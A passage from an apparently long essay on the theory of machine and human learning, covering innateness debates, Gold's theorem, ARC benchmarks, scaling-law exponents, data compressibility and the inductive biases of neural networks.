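Few empiricists deny that minds have innate structure. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) discusses the psychologist Gary Marcus's formula for cognition as a function of algorithms, formats for representing information, innate knowledge and experience. Marcus describes empiricists as people who set the formats and the innate knowledge to zero. Buckner answers that nearly all influential empiricists accepted innate structure, since a mind without any would learn no more than a rock. He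 thinks nativists and empiricists disagree about how much is innate and whether it includes abstract knowledge of the world. He proposes to settle this by experiment, building some systems with such knowledge programmed in and others with only general abilities to acquire it.

### Gold's theorem and the poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus holds that children have innate knowledge of grammar. To turn "The dog is hungry" into the question "Is the dog hungry?", a child could move the first "is" to the front or move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for every simple sentence, but the first turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested children between three and five in 1987 and found no errors of this kind. Chomsky held that children rarely hear the sentences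 that would show them which rule is right, so they must begin with a preference for rules about phrases over rules about word order.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz replied in 2002 that the crucial sentences aren't as rare as Chomsky supposed. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on transcripts of adults talking to children. The networks predicted the text well but tended to follow the wrong rule for forming questions. This supports Chomsky on one point, that ordinary networks need some further bias or other data to learn the rule that children learn. However, the networks had only the transcripts, while children also see what the words refer to.

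In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about a learner that hears an endless series of grammatical sentences from one language, in any order, with every sentence of the language eventually appearing. After each sentence the learner guesses a grammar, and it succeeds if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct guess. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. People often cite the theorem as proof that no child could learn a grammar from examples alone, which is a broader claim than the one Gold proved.

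A set of languages made of laughter shows why. In language 1 the only sentence is "ha". Language 2 adds "ha ha", language 3 adds "ha ha ha", and so on, and one further language, the infinite one, contains every number of repetitions. A malicious speaker repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1. The learner must eventually do so, because "ha" might be the only sentence. The speaker then says "ha ha" until the learner guesses language 2, and continues like this forever. The learner hears every sentence of the infinite language but never settles on that language.

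Gold's theorem doesn't show that any particular language is unlearnable, since a learner that always guesses English would succeed with English. It also doesn't apply to the class of human languages unless that class includes every finite language, which seems unlikely. The theorem also lets the speaker present sentences in the worst possible order. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner can identify grammars of a common type from grammatical sentences alone if the speaker produces them at random, with fixed probabilities. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi used Solomonoff's prior to get positive results for computable languages in general. The theorem therefore shows that a child, like every learner, needs some restriction or preference, but it doesn't show whether that restriction or preference is specific to language.

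### Impossible languages

In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. If so, a language model would have none of the biases that make human languages the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on about 100 million words of English, and trained others on the same text altered in ways not found in any human language. In some versions they shuffled each sentence, either at random or within windows of three, five or ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and in others they reversed part of it. One version put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb, so the model had to count.

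The models learned ordinary English most efficiently. They did worst on the random shuffles, and the counting languages came much closer to English. Some of this gap has nothing to do with learning, because randomly shuffling a five-word sentence gives 120 possible orders, which can add up to 6.9 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. The counting languages are a fairer test because the text stays predictable. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that even these don't test Chomsky's idea properly, because the marker in the comparison language came right after the verb. A proper test would compare a rule that counts words with a rule that places the marker at the end of a phrase.

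Later experiments with more languages weakened the original result. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 on 12 languages from four families. It could usually distinguish a real language from its altered versions, but some altered languages were easier for it than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of alterations and reported that in most cases the model learned the real and the impossible version equally easily. On this evidence, such models do have a relevant bias against heavily shuffled languages, but may have almost none against subtler changes. If the models had clearly learned real languages more easily, that would have been a problem for nativists, because nobody had built any grammar into the network. That they did not suggests that human learners have some further bias, which could come from memory limits, the need to communicate or innate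 grammar.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (innate knowledge), its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because an engineer can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

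The three-switch panel roughly illustrates this accounting. A learner that considers only counting rules begins with four of the eight bits that specify the wiring. If the panel follows such a rule, this learner needs half as much data as one that considers every function. Chollet wouldn't call it more intelligent for this, because its designer supplied those four bits. His formal version measures these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, so it also depends on the arbitrary choice of machine. Someone must also choose the range of tasks, and Chollet chose tasks that people can do.

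His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation that the solver must apply to a new grid. Chollet designed them to need only knowledge that young children have, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. Language models did badly for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and critics took this as a sign that such models could only recombine what they had memorised. By 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% on this first version, for about half a dollar per puzzle.

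The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with interactive environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. People can solve all of the environments. In the revised version of the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to the Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

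The Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for September, one for each harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and which the Foundation uses to compare them. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context. Both scores came out on the same day, so the difference isn't progress over time.

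These results remove a favourite piece of evidence that networks trained on huge amounts of data can't deal with novelty. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that each new kind of problem needs its own mechanism. But they don't establish how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's definition, because a score leaves out the priors and experience behind it, and nobody has measured those. The 37-point gap between harnesses gives the sceptics some support, because much of what looked like a property of the model was a property of the model and its harness together. Still, managing context is useful in almost any long task, so the adaptation involved looks fairly general.

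### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reads the history of AI in the opposite way to the nativists. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made quick progress and then lost to general methods that could use more computation. Deep search won in chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-made ones. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only search and learning, which can discover the rest.

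Sutton nevertheless agrees with Ngo about a great deal. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. But he expects the process that produces those contents to be simple. This view resembles Kosoy's distinction between evolution and birds, and is compatible with Zador's argument, since evolution is a very long search.

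The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the winning methods contain more human knowledge than Sutton allows. Engineers designed convolutional networks, for example, around the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any method that works needs some assumption of this kind, however general the method looks. Sutton's examples show that weak assumptions with plenty of computation have usually beaten strong ones. But the examples come mostly from fields where data or simulated games were plentiful, so they are a poor guide to problems where each observation is hard to obtain. Sutton also doubts that language models are a pure case of his lesson. In a 2025 interview he pointed out that they depend on text that people wrote, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

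### Intelligence without a single scale

Some philosophers argue that there is no single quantity for a theory of intelligence to explain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. But they deny that anyone can turn this into a single score without making arbitrary choices. If one model weights all the possible tasks in one way and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, some other model with equally sensible weights will give a very different number. They also warn against judging a system by one kind of test. A high IQ score may indicate broader ability in people, because the two are correlated in humans, but it needn't do so in a machine. Similarly, mistaking a strawberry for a poodle doesn't by itself show that an image classifier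 has low general ability, because people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show.

Leike and Hutter's results support the claim about weights, since an agent that does nothing can score highly under a suitable choice of universal machine. But a theory can be compact without ranking everything on one scale. Momentum, Ngo's example of a simple quantity, has a direction as well as a size, so it doesn't put moving bodies in a single order. Wolpert's formula for how well a learner matches its problems is short, and it implies that the ranking of learners changes with the problems.

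A more radical pluralism would threaten even conditional theories. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts it with "intelligence realism", the view that all intelligent systems approximate one universal process, and classifies both AIXI and Chollet's test as realist. One of the paper's examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, where an animal would do better to use landmarks. Realists reply that both animals are solving the same problem, finding a path under uncertainty, with different information. Radical pluralists answer that this problem exists only in the analyst's mind.

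Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralism counts every strategy that suits its surroundings as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word explains nothing. They suggest that pluralists might study other properties instead, such as how efficient a system is in its environment or how dangerous it is to others.

The realists have the stronger argument about the ant. Suppose an animal has two independent estimates of where its nest is, one from tracking its own movements and one from landmarks. The most accurate way to combine them is to weight each in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error. If tracking is typically wrong by one metre and landmarks by three, tracking gets 90% of the weight. In a forest where the errors are reversed, it gets 10%. The same formula gives opposite strategies in the two places, so it's no objection to a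 general theory that the best strategy depends on the surroundings. But the formula can't provide the sizes of the errors or show that the ant is trying to get home, and biologists had to go to the desert to learn those things.

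## What makes the world learnable

An ant that steers by landmarks relies on those landmarks staying in place. Every learner needs some such regularity, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner can beat chance on average across all possible worlds. The regularities of the real world therefore matter as much to a theory of intelligence as the learner's design. If theorists could derive these regularities without data, they could derive much more of the theory that way too.

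### Compressible data

One possible reason the world is learnable is that its data can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues restate the no-free-lunch theorem in terms of compression. Suppose a data set has two classes and a classifier gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. Anyone who has the classifier can record each label in log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, instead of one bit. A million labels then take about 152,000 bits, and including a 50,000-bit classifier brings the total to about 202,000 bits, down from a million. But random labels almost never compress, so no short classifier can predict them well.

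The theorem makes this exact. If someone picks n labels evenly at random from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

Here K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. CE(p) is its cross-entropy, the average of ln(1/q), where q is the probability it gives to the correct label. Giving each of two classes a probability of 1/2 scores 0.693. With a million random labels, a classifier of 50,000 bits can't score below about 0.658. This theorem covers the training data as well as unseen cases, while Wolpert's applies only to unseen cases. To fit random labels perfectly, a classifier has to be about as long as the list of labels.

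Goldblum and colleagues then checked whether real data look random in this sense. They used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and the speech recordings in LibriSpeech to 8.36 gigabytes. Both sizes include the decompression program. If all files of the original size were equally likely, the chance of compressing the reviews this far would be less than one in 10 to the power 1.29 billion.

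That number is less impressive than it looks because it excludes only the even weighting of all files. In a file this large, even a slight departure from that weighting, such as "e" being more common than "z", produces an extremely small probability. Comparing the files with shuffled versions is more informative. After random shuffling, the reviews compressed only to 836.7 megabytes, more than twice their compressed size before, so their order contains a great deal of structure. Shuffling increased the compressed size of the speech data by only 16%, to 9.69 gigabytes. This may be partly because bzip2 compresses sound poorly, and any compressor gives only an upper bound on complexity.

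Goldblum and colleagues also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The 50,000 training labels take up about 21 kilobytes. Encoding a trained network's weights, its code (about 2.5 kilobytes) and its mistakes took much less space in total. However, researchers mostly collect data sets in which they expect to find a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues accept that mathematics can't prove facts about the distribution of real data sets, so they can't be sure their findings hold for all of them.

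Learnable data must be compressible, but they must also have structure that a learner can find in a reasonable time. For example, the outputs of a secure pseudorandom function have a very short description, but no fast learner can predict them.

### The argument from physics

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) offers an explanation from physics for such structure. A greyscale image with a million pixels, each at one of 256 levels, can take 256 to the power 1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for the probability that an image shows a cat would need a separate number for every form, but networks with a few million weights estimate that probability well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue that the laws of physics produce only a minute fraction of all imaginable data sets, and that this fraction closely resembles the one that neural networks can handle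 with few parameters.

They give the example of a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. The surprisal of a recording is −ln p, where p is its probability, and it can be written as a polynomial in the n readings. (Physicists call the same quantity a Hamiltonian.) An unrestricted polynomial can have any number of coefficients. If n is 1,000 and no term multiplies more than two readings together, 501,501 coefficients remain. If only neighbouring readings interact, a few thousand remain, and if the rule is also the same at every moment, three are enough. Physical laws tend to have all these properties. Their polynomials are usually of degree two to four, and the standard model of particle physics needs only 32 parameters. Neural networks can exploit this because four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

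The argument for deep networks starts from the fact that complicated things usually arise through a series of simpler steps. For example, about ten cosmological parameters determine the density ripples in the early universe, the ripples determine the pattern of the microwave background, and a satellite records that pattern, along with radio noise from our galaxy, in a data set of about 10¹² numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that an ideal learner can work backwards through such a series one step at a time and lose no information except what the noise has already destroyed. A network with a layer for each step can do the same, whereas a network with a single hidden layer would need 2ⁿ neurons just to multiply n numbers, or over a million for 20 of them. Poggio derives a similar compositional structure from efficient computation instead of physics.

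Mathematics helps justify some of the premises. The central limit theorem explains why a sum of many small, independent influences has a surprisal of degree two. Renormalisation theory explains why terms of high degree often become negligible for anyone who observes only large-scale quantities. But these results depend on assumptions about how the parts of a system interact. Physicists discovered by experiment that influences are local, that the laws are the same everywhere and that the standard model has degree four, and they had to measure its parameters. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) likewise treats symmetry and locality as facts about the dynamics of our world.

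The laws of physics allow learnable data but don't guarantee it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a simple system usually looks complicated when an observer misses some of its variables, and that whether locality helps depends on the application. A photograph, for example, leaves out nearly everything about a scene, including its depth. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* objects that the functions worth explaining are those that recognise a dog from pixels, and that a low polynomial degree doesn't pick these out. The objection is strong, because a chip that encrypts messages obeys the same local, symmetric laws as a dog, yet its output is unlearnable. Lin and colleagues also consider only which functions a small network can represent, not how quickly training would find them.

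### Word counts and image spectra

Researchers can look for regularities directly in the data. Zipf's law says that a word's frequency in a large body of text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed the law exactly, the top 100 words would make up about 46% of the text and the rarest 25,000 only 6%. Photographs have a comparable regularity. If a photograph is split into waves, from broad shading to fine detail, the power of the waves falls roughly with the square of their frequency, so detail that is twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. As a result, nearby pixels tend to be alike, and the statistics stay much the same when the camera zooms in or out.

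Nobody deduced either law from the idea of a text or a picture, and neither captures most of what a learner uses. Shuffling all the words in a book leaves the word counts unchanged but destroys the grammar and meaning. Shifting each of the waves that make up a photograph by a random amount preserves the power of every wave but leaves a cloudy texture with no objects in it. To recognise objects, a learner has to use relationships among many pixels at once, and no short law describes those relationships.

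The two regularities still matter because theorists have suspected that they set the speed of learning. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) describe this as a popular suggestion in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* and then test it.

### Exponents as a test

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as its training data or its size grows. For D units of data, it usually has the form

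L(D) = E + B × D^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of data removes, and B is a constant. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls towards E as data is added. If α is 0.3, ten times as much data roughly halves the loss above E. If α is 0.1, the same increase reduces it by only about 21%, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much data. Deriving α would be a sharp test for any theory of what makes the world learnable, because anyone can check the predicted value by training networks.

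Even measuring α takes care. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted published results for a series of language models and found that leaving out the floor changed the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two. They expect the same to apply to a well-known early estimate of 0.07.

Theorists can derive the exponent without data in one situation. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues consider a model of fixed size trained on more and more data. Its predictions approach a limit, and the loss due to random variation between samples shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data. The exponent is therefore 1, provided that training and the loss are smooth. Their experiments agreed for several kinds of network and data set. But they think practical training is closer to the opposite situation, where the model is large and the shortage of data limits how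 finely it can resolve the pattern.

For that situation they treat the data as points on a surface with d dimensions, which may be far fewer than the number of pixels. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a plane and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. With D points, the typical distance is therefore proportional to D^(−1/d). If a network draws straight lines between its training points, its error is proportional to the square of that distance, and a squared-error loss is proportional to the fourth power. The loss then falls as D^(−4/d), and the exponent 4/d would be 0.1 for a surface with 40 dimensions and 0.3 for one with about 13.

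The formula worked well when Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks and controlled d. On standard image sets the relationship was less clear. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan had earlier estimated d for some small data sets and found that it helped to predict how loss falls with model size, in work summarised in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). Other results suggest that the exponent depends more on the images than on the classification task. Merging the 100 classes of an image set into broader categories did not visibly change the exponent, while adding noise to the images changed it a great deal.

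*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) disputes the idea of separate regimes. In the linear models it studies, the exponent for whichever of data and model size is the bottleneck depends on the data and the model, while the exponent for the other is 1. Either way, the exponent that matters most in practice must be measured, because nobody can calculate the dimension of a set of photographs without examining them.

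Linear models also show how a power law in the data can produce one in the loss. Suppose the data contain many independent patterns, and the i-th strongest has strength proportional to i^(−1−α). If D examples are enough to learn roughly the D strongest patterns, the remaining loss comes from the rest, whose total strength is proportional to D^(−α). Measuring the spectrum of pattern strengths would then give the loss exponent directly.

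### From random graphs to language

Barkeshli and colleagues found that a model's loss can follow a power law even when its training data doesn't. They built a random network of about 8,000 points with 50,000 links and generated sequences by following randomly chosen links from point to point. Neither the number of links at each point nor the sequences followed a power law. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next point. The loss still fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of about 0.75. The best exponential curve had 24 times the squared error of this fit.

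They also simplified language in stages. For the simplest version, they generated text in which each token depends only on the one before, with frequencies taken from real web pages. For the intermediate versions, they used text generated by small transformers trained on those pages. They then trained a two-layer transformer on each version.

| Training text | Estimated floor E | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
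|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from pairs of tokens | 5.40 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Original web pages | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The floor falls as the text gains structure, because context makes the next token easier to predict. The exponent for model size also falls, but the exponent for data barely changes. So text can contain much more structure without becoming noticeably slower to learn, at least for a small transformer.

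In these experiments, the exponents depended on the learner as well as the data. On the random graph, a learner that counts how often each point follows each other point would eventually reach an exponent of 1, but the transformer reached only 0.75. On real text, the model-size exponent fell from 0.5 to 0.35 when the network was set up in a different standard way, with larger batches and longer contexts. Any theory that predicts exponents from the world therefore has to specify which learner it applies to.

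*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) has gone furthest with real text. It takes an idea suggested by earlier work on artificial grammars, that more data allows a model to use longer contexts, and turns it into a formula with two measured quantities.

The first is how quickly the connection between tokens weakens with distance. They found the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart and assumed that it falls as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P, so a network can detect the real one only while n^(−β) is larger than that. The longest useful distance is therefore about P^(1/(2β)). The second quantity is the benefit of context. If a reader knows the previous n tokens, the remaining uncertainty about the next one falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). Putting the longest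 useful distance in place of n gives the exponent:

α = γ / (2β)

γ was 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. At the TinyStories value, doubling the usable context removes about a fifth of the avoidable uncertainty. If β were 1, for illustration, that doubling would need four times the data and α would be about 0.16. Cagnetta and colleagues trained two families of transformer on both collections and report very good agreement between the predicted and measured exponents, with no adjustable parameters.

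The result is impressive, but it isn't derived from the text alone. There are far too many possible long contexts to measure γ for them by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimate it from the losses of trained networks. Three network designs gave consistent values, which is a good reason to treat γ as a property of the text. The formula also assumes that a network quickly learns nearly everything within its usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks and for models that count short sequences, so the assumption is partly about the learner. One of the two text collections is also artificial and unusually simple.

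Simon and colleagues still count the prediction of scaling laws among the open problems, which seems right. The formula is a good conditional theory of one exponent, for deep networks short of data, but it needs tests on larger and more varied collections. Even if it passes them all, people will still have to measure β and γ, because no mathematical principle fixes how quickly English words lose their connection to one another.

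### What a limited observer can extract

An exponent describes how fast a learner improves, but not how much it learns. Standard measures of information don't give that amount either. Kolmogorov complexity is tiny for the outputs of a pseudorandom function and huge for a list of coin tosses, yet a realistic learner learns nothing from either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for the learner's limits.

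Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Among the models that run within that limit, they choose the one with the smallest total of its own length and the length of the data when encoded with its help. The information in that model is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that the observer can extract. The length of the encoded data measures what looks random to that observer.

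The area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate. If a network reads a million tokens while its loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3, the area is a million bits. The area is small for highly repetitive text, because the loss drops almost immediately, and almost zero for random passwords, because the loss never drops. It is large for ordinary prose and working code. The estimate also depends on how well the network is trained, since a badly tuned network learns slowly and so produces a larger area from the same data.

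By this measure, a simple rule can produce more structure than it contains. In Conway's Game of Life, a few lines of code determine how cells on a grid live and die. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the code and would need only that. A limited observer does better to learn how gliders and other emergent patterns move and collide, which takes a longer description than the rule. The order of the data also matters. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although both orders contain the same amount of information under classical information theory.

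Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity correlates with success on unfamiliar kinds of task, and helps explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. They warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a model extracts may be irrelevant to that task.

The definition is mathematical, but the value it gives for English or photographs depends on the data and on how much computation the observer can do. Someone could compute the value for the Game of Life without observing the outside world, but would need observations to find it for a forest or a newspaper.

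### Do observers guarantee a regular world?

Someone might reply that nobody needs to measure whether the world is learnable, because observers can exist only where the world is regular. In an irregular world, an animal couldn't use the places and smells that led to food yesterday to find it today, and genes couldn't pass on a body that kept working. Anyone who asks whether the world is learnable therefore already lives in one that is. Cosmologists argue similarly that people were bound to find themselves on a planet that can support life.

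The argument has some force, but we still need an assumption about the future. If every possible history of the world is equally likely, discarding those without observers today still leaves every possible tomorrow equally common. Similarly, the survivors in Ebtekar and colleagues' toy population did no better than chance on day four. The existence of observers therefore implies, at most, that the world has been regular so far. Expecting it to stay regular requires induction, which raises Hume's problem again.

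A defender can drop the equal weighting and give regular worlds some probability from the start. Observers are far more likely in those worlds, so their existence becomes strong evidence for regularity. But this version needs a prior, which is what was in dispute, and it relies on the existence of observers, which is an easy observation to make but still not a theorem.

The argument also puts only a weak constraint on how learnable the world is. Survival requires fruit to ripen and stones to fall predictably, but it doesn't require distant galaxies to obey the same laws as a desk lamp, or anyone to be able to predict a protein's shape. Observers could exist whether the scaling exponent for images was 0.1 or 0.3, although learning to see from examples would take vastly more data at 0.1. A quantitative theory needs those numbers, so the degree of learnability it depends on has to be measured.

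Selection explains why language is learnable better than it explains why galaxies are. Children have to learn every language anew, and a construction that they couldn't pick up from the sentences they hear would disappear within a generation or two. Text therefore had to be learnable by people, with whatever biases people have, but not necessarily by a neural network, which may be biased towards quite different rules.

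## What inductive biases neural networks have

A network with millions of weights can usually fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, and these fits give different predictions for new cases. Which fit the network learns depends on biases that engineers mostly didn't design.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that the size of the hypothesis class can't explain why networks generalise. They replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs with one of the ten classes picked at random, so the photographs carried no information about their labels. With unchanged settings, the networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

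| Network | Weights | Accuracy on new photographs after training on true labels | Accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

All three networks fitted more than 99.8% of their training labels in both cases. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of about a million images in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of randomly assigned labels. Networks also fitted the labels when the images were random noise.

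A class that can produce every labelling of 50,000 photographs has at least 10 to the power 50,000 members. The PAC bound on the error rate is then 2.3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The part of the class that training can reach must also be very large, because training reached the random labellings too. The network, its size and the training method were the same in both experiments, so nothing calculated from those alone can explain why one network generalised and the other didn't. An explanation has to involve the labels.

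Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual *regularisers*, techniques that discourage complicated fits, such as a penalty on large weights. The small Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy with two of them and 85.75% without, so regularisers helped but weren't the main reason for its success.

### A flexible class with a preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that none of this calls for a new theory. A learner can have a huge hypothesis class and still generalise, provided that it prefers some members to others. He calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias*, in contrast to a hard restriction like considering only counting rules for the panel. His example is a polynomial of high degree, with coefficients chosen to minimise

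error on the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, and γ is a number above 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x, but 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰. When the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial becomes nearly a straight line, because higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. When the data are pure noise and the first term of the formula has enough weight, the polynomial uses its higher terms to pass through every point. It therefore behaves much as the networks did. In Wilson's tests, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as unpenalised ones of degree 2 and degree 15, with both small and large amounts of data.

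He also has a theorem, in a form that textbooks have long contained. Someone fixes a prior P over hypotheses before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h then satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on n training cases + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The size of the class doesn't appear in this bound. If P(h) is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of h in bits under some code, a shorter description gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose a network fits the 50,000 photographs perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits. At 99% confidence, its error rate on new photographs is at most about 26%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels needs at least 166,000 bits, which raises the bound to 107% and so guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore gives different guarantees for the two experiments, which the PAC bound couldn't do.

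The bound is less useful when some labels are wrong. If 20% of the labels are random mistakes, a network that fits them all must store which labels are wrong and what each wrong label is, which takes about 68,000 bits. The bound then can't go below 69%, however well the network does in practice. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give a general reason in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If even the best rule gets a share q of the noisy labels wrong, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least q between its error rates on training and new cases, so no bound on that gap can fall below q, however much data there is. Yet networks and simpler models often predict reasonably well after fitting noisy labels perfectly, which is called *benign overfitting* or benign interpolation.

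Sterkenburg and colleagues mainly object that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with good generalisation. Wilson's bound doesn't supply that connection, because it would hold equally well for a code that gives its shortest descriptions to bizarre functions. The bound depends on someone choosing the code before seeing the data and on the trained network having a short description in that code. Wilson is right that old mathematics can certify a network that has already compressed well, but Sterkenburg and colleagues rightly point out that it doesn't explain why networks trained on real data compress well, or why a preference for short programs should beat some other preference.

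### Double descent

The same preference accounts for *double descent*. As engineers add parameters to a model, its error on new cases often falls, rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. The second fall surprised many people because textbooks associated larger models with overfitting. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made the pattern famous in 2019, but Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and others in 1989. It also occurs in linear models and random forests.

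A linear model shows how extra parameters can reduce the harm from fitting noise. Suppose the model has to fit a measurement error of 0.5 exactly, using one weight on a feature that equals 0.1. The weight must be 5, so in a new case where the feature equals 1, the prediction is off by 5. If the model has 100 more features, each equal to 1 or −1, many sets of weights fit the measurement. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights overall, which spreads the error across the new features, giving each a weight of about 0.005 in size. In a new case with random signs, the contributions of these weights mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.05.

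Spreading a real pattern over useless features would weaken it in the same way. More parameters therefore help only if the smallest weights keep the pattern while diluting the noise. Whether they do depends on how the features relate to the target. Wilson's account is less exact for deep networks. He argues that the weights that give simple, compressible fits take up a larger share of the weights that fit the data as a network grows, so training is more likely to reach them. He calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger networks have a stronger bias of this kind.

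### Counting what random networks compute

If simple functions take up more of the weight space, random weights should produce them often. A single neuron already shows the effect. Suppose its inputs are two switches and its output is a lamp. It has a weight for each switch and a constant, each set to either 1 or −1. It adds the constant to the weights of the switches that are on, and lights the lamp if the total is above zero. Three of the eight possible settings leave the lamp off whatever the switches do, and the other five each give a different function. The remaining ten of the 16 possible functions of two switches never occur.

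A single neuron can't compute every function, so some bias was inevitable. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network that can compute almost all functions of its seven on-off inputs. It had two hidden layers of 40 *ReLU* neurons, which pass on a positive total and replace a negative one with zero. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

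The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function should therefore appear in about 1.1% of random networks, whereas each function would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all were equally likely. The formula has no adjustable parameters and fits well, but ten billion samples can test it only for the most common functions, a small part of a range that would cover 39 orders of magnitude.

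Common functions had short descriptions, as a bound from algorithmic information theory predicts:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

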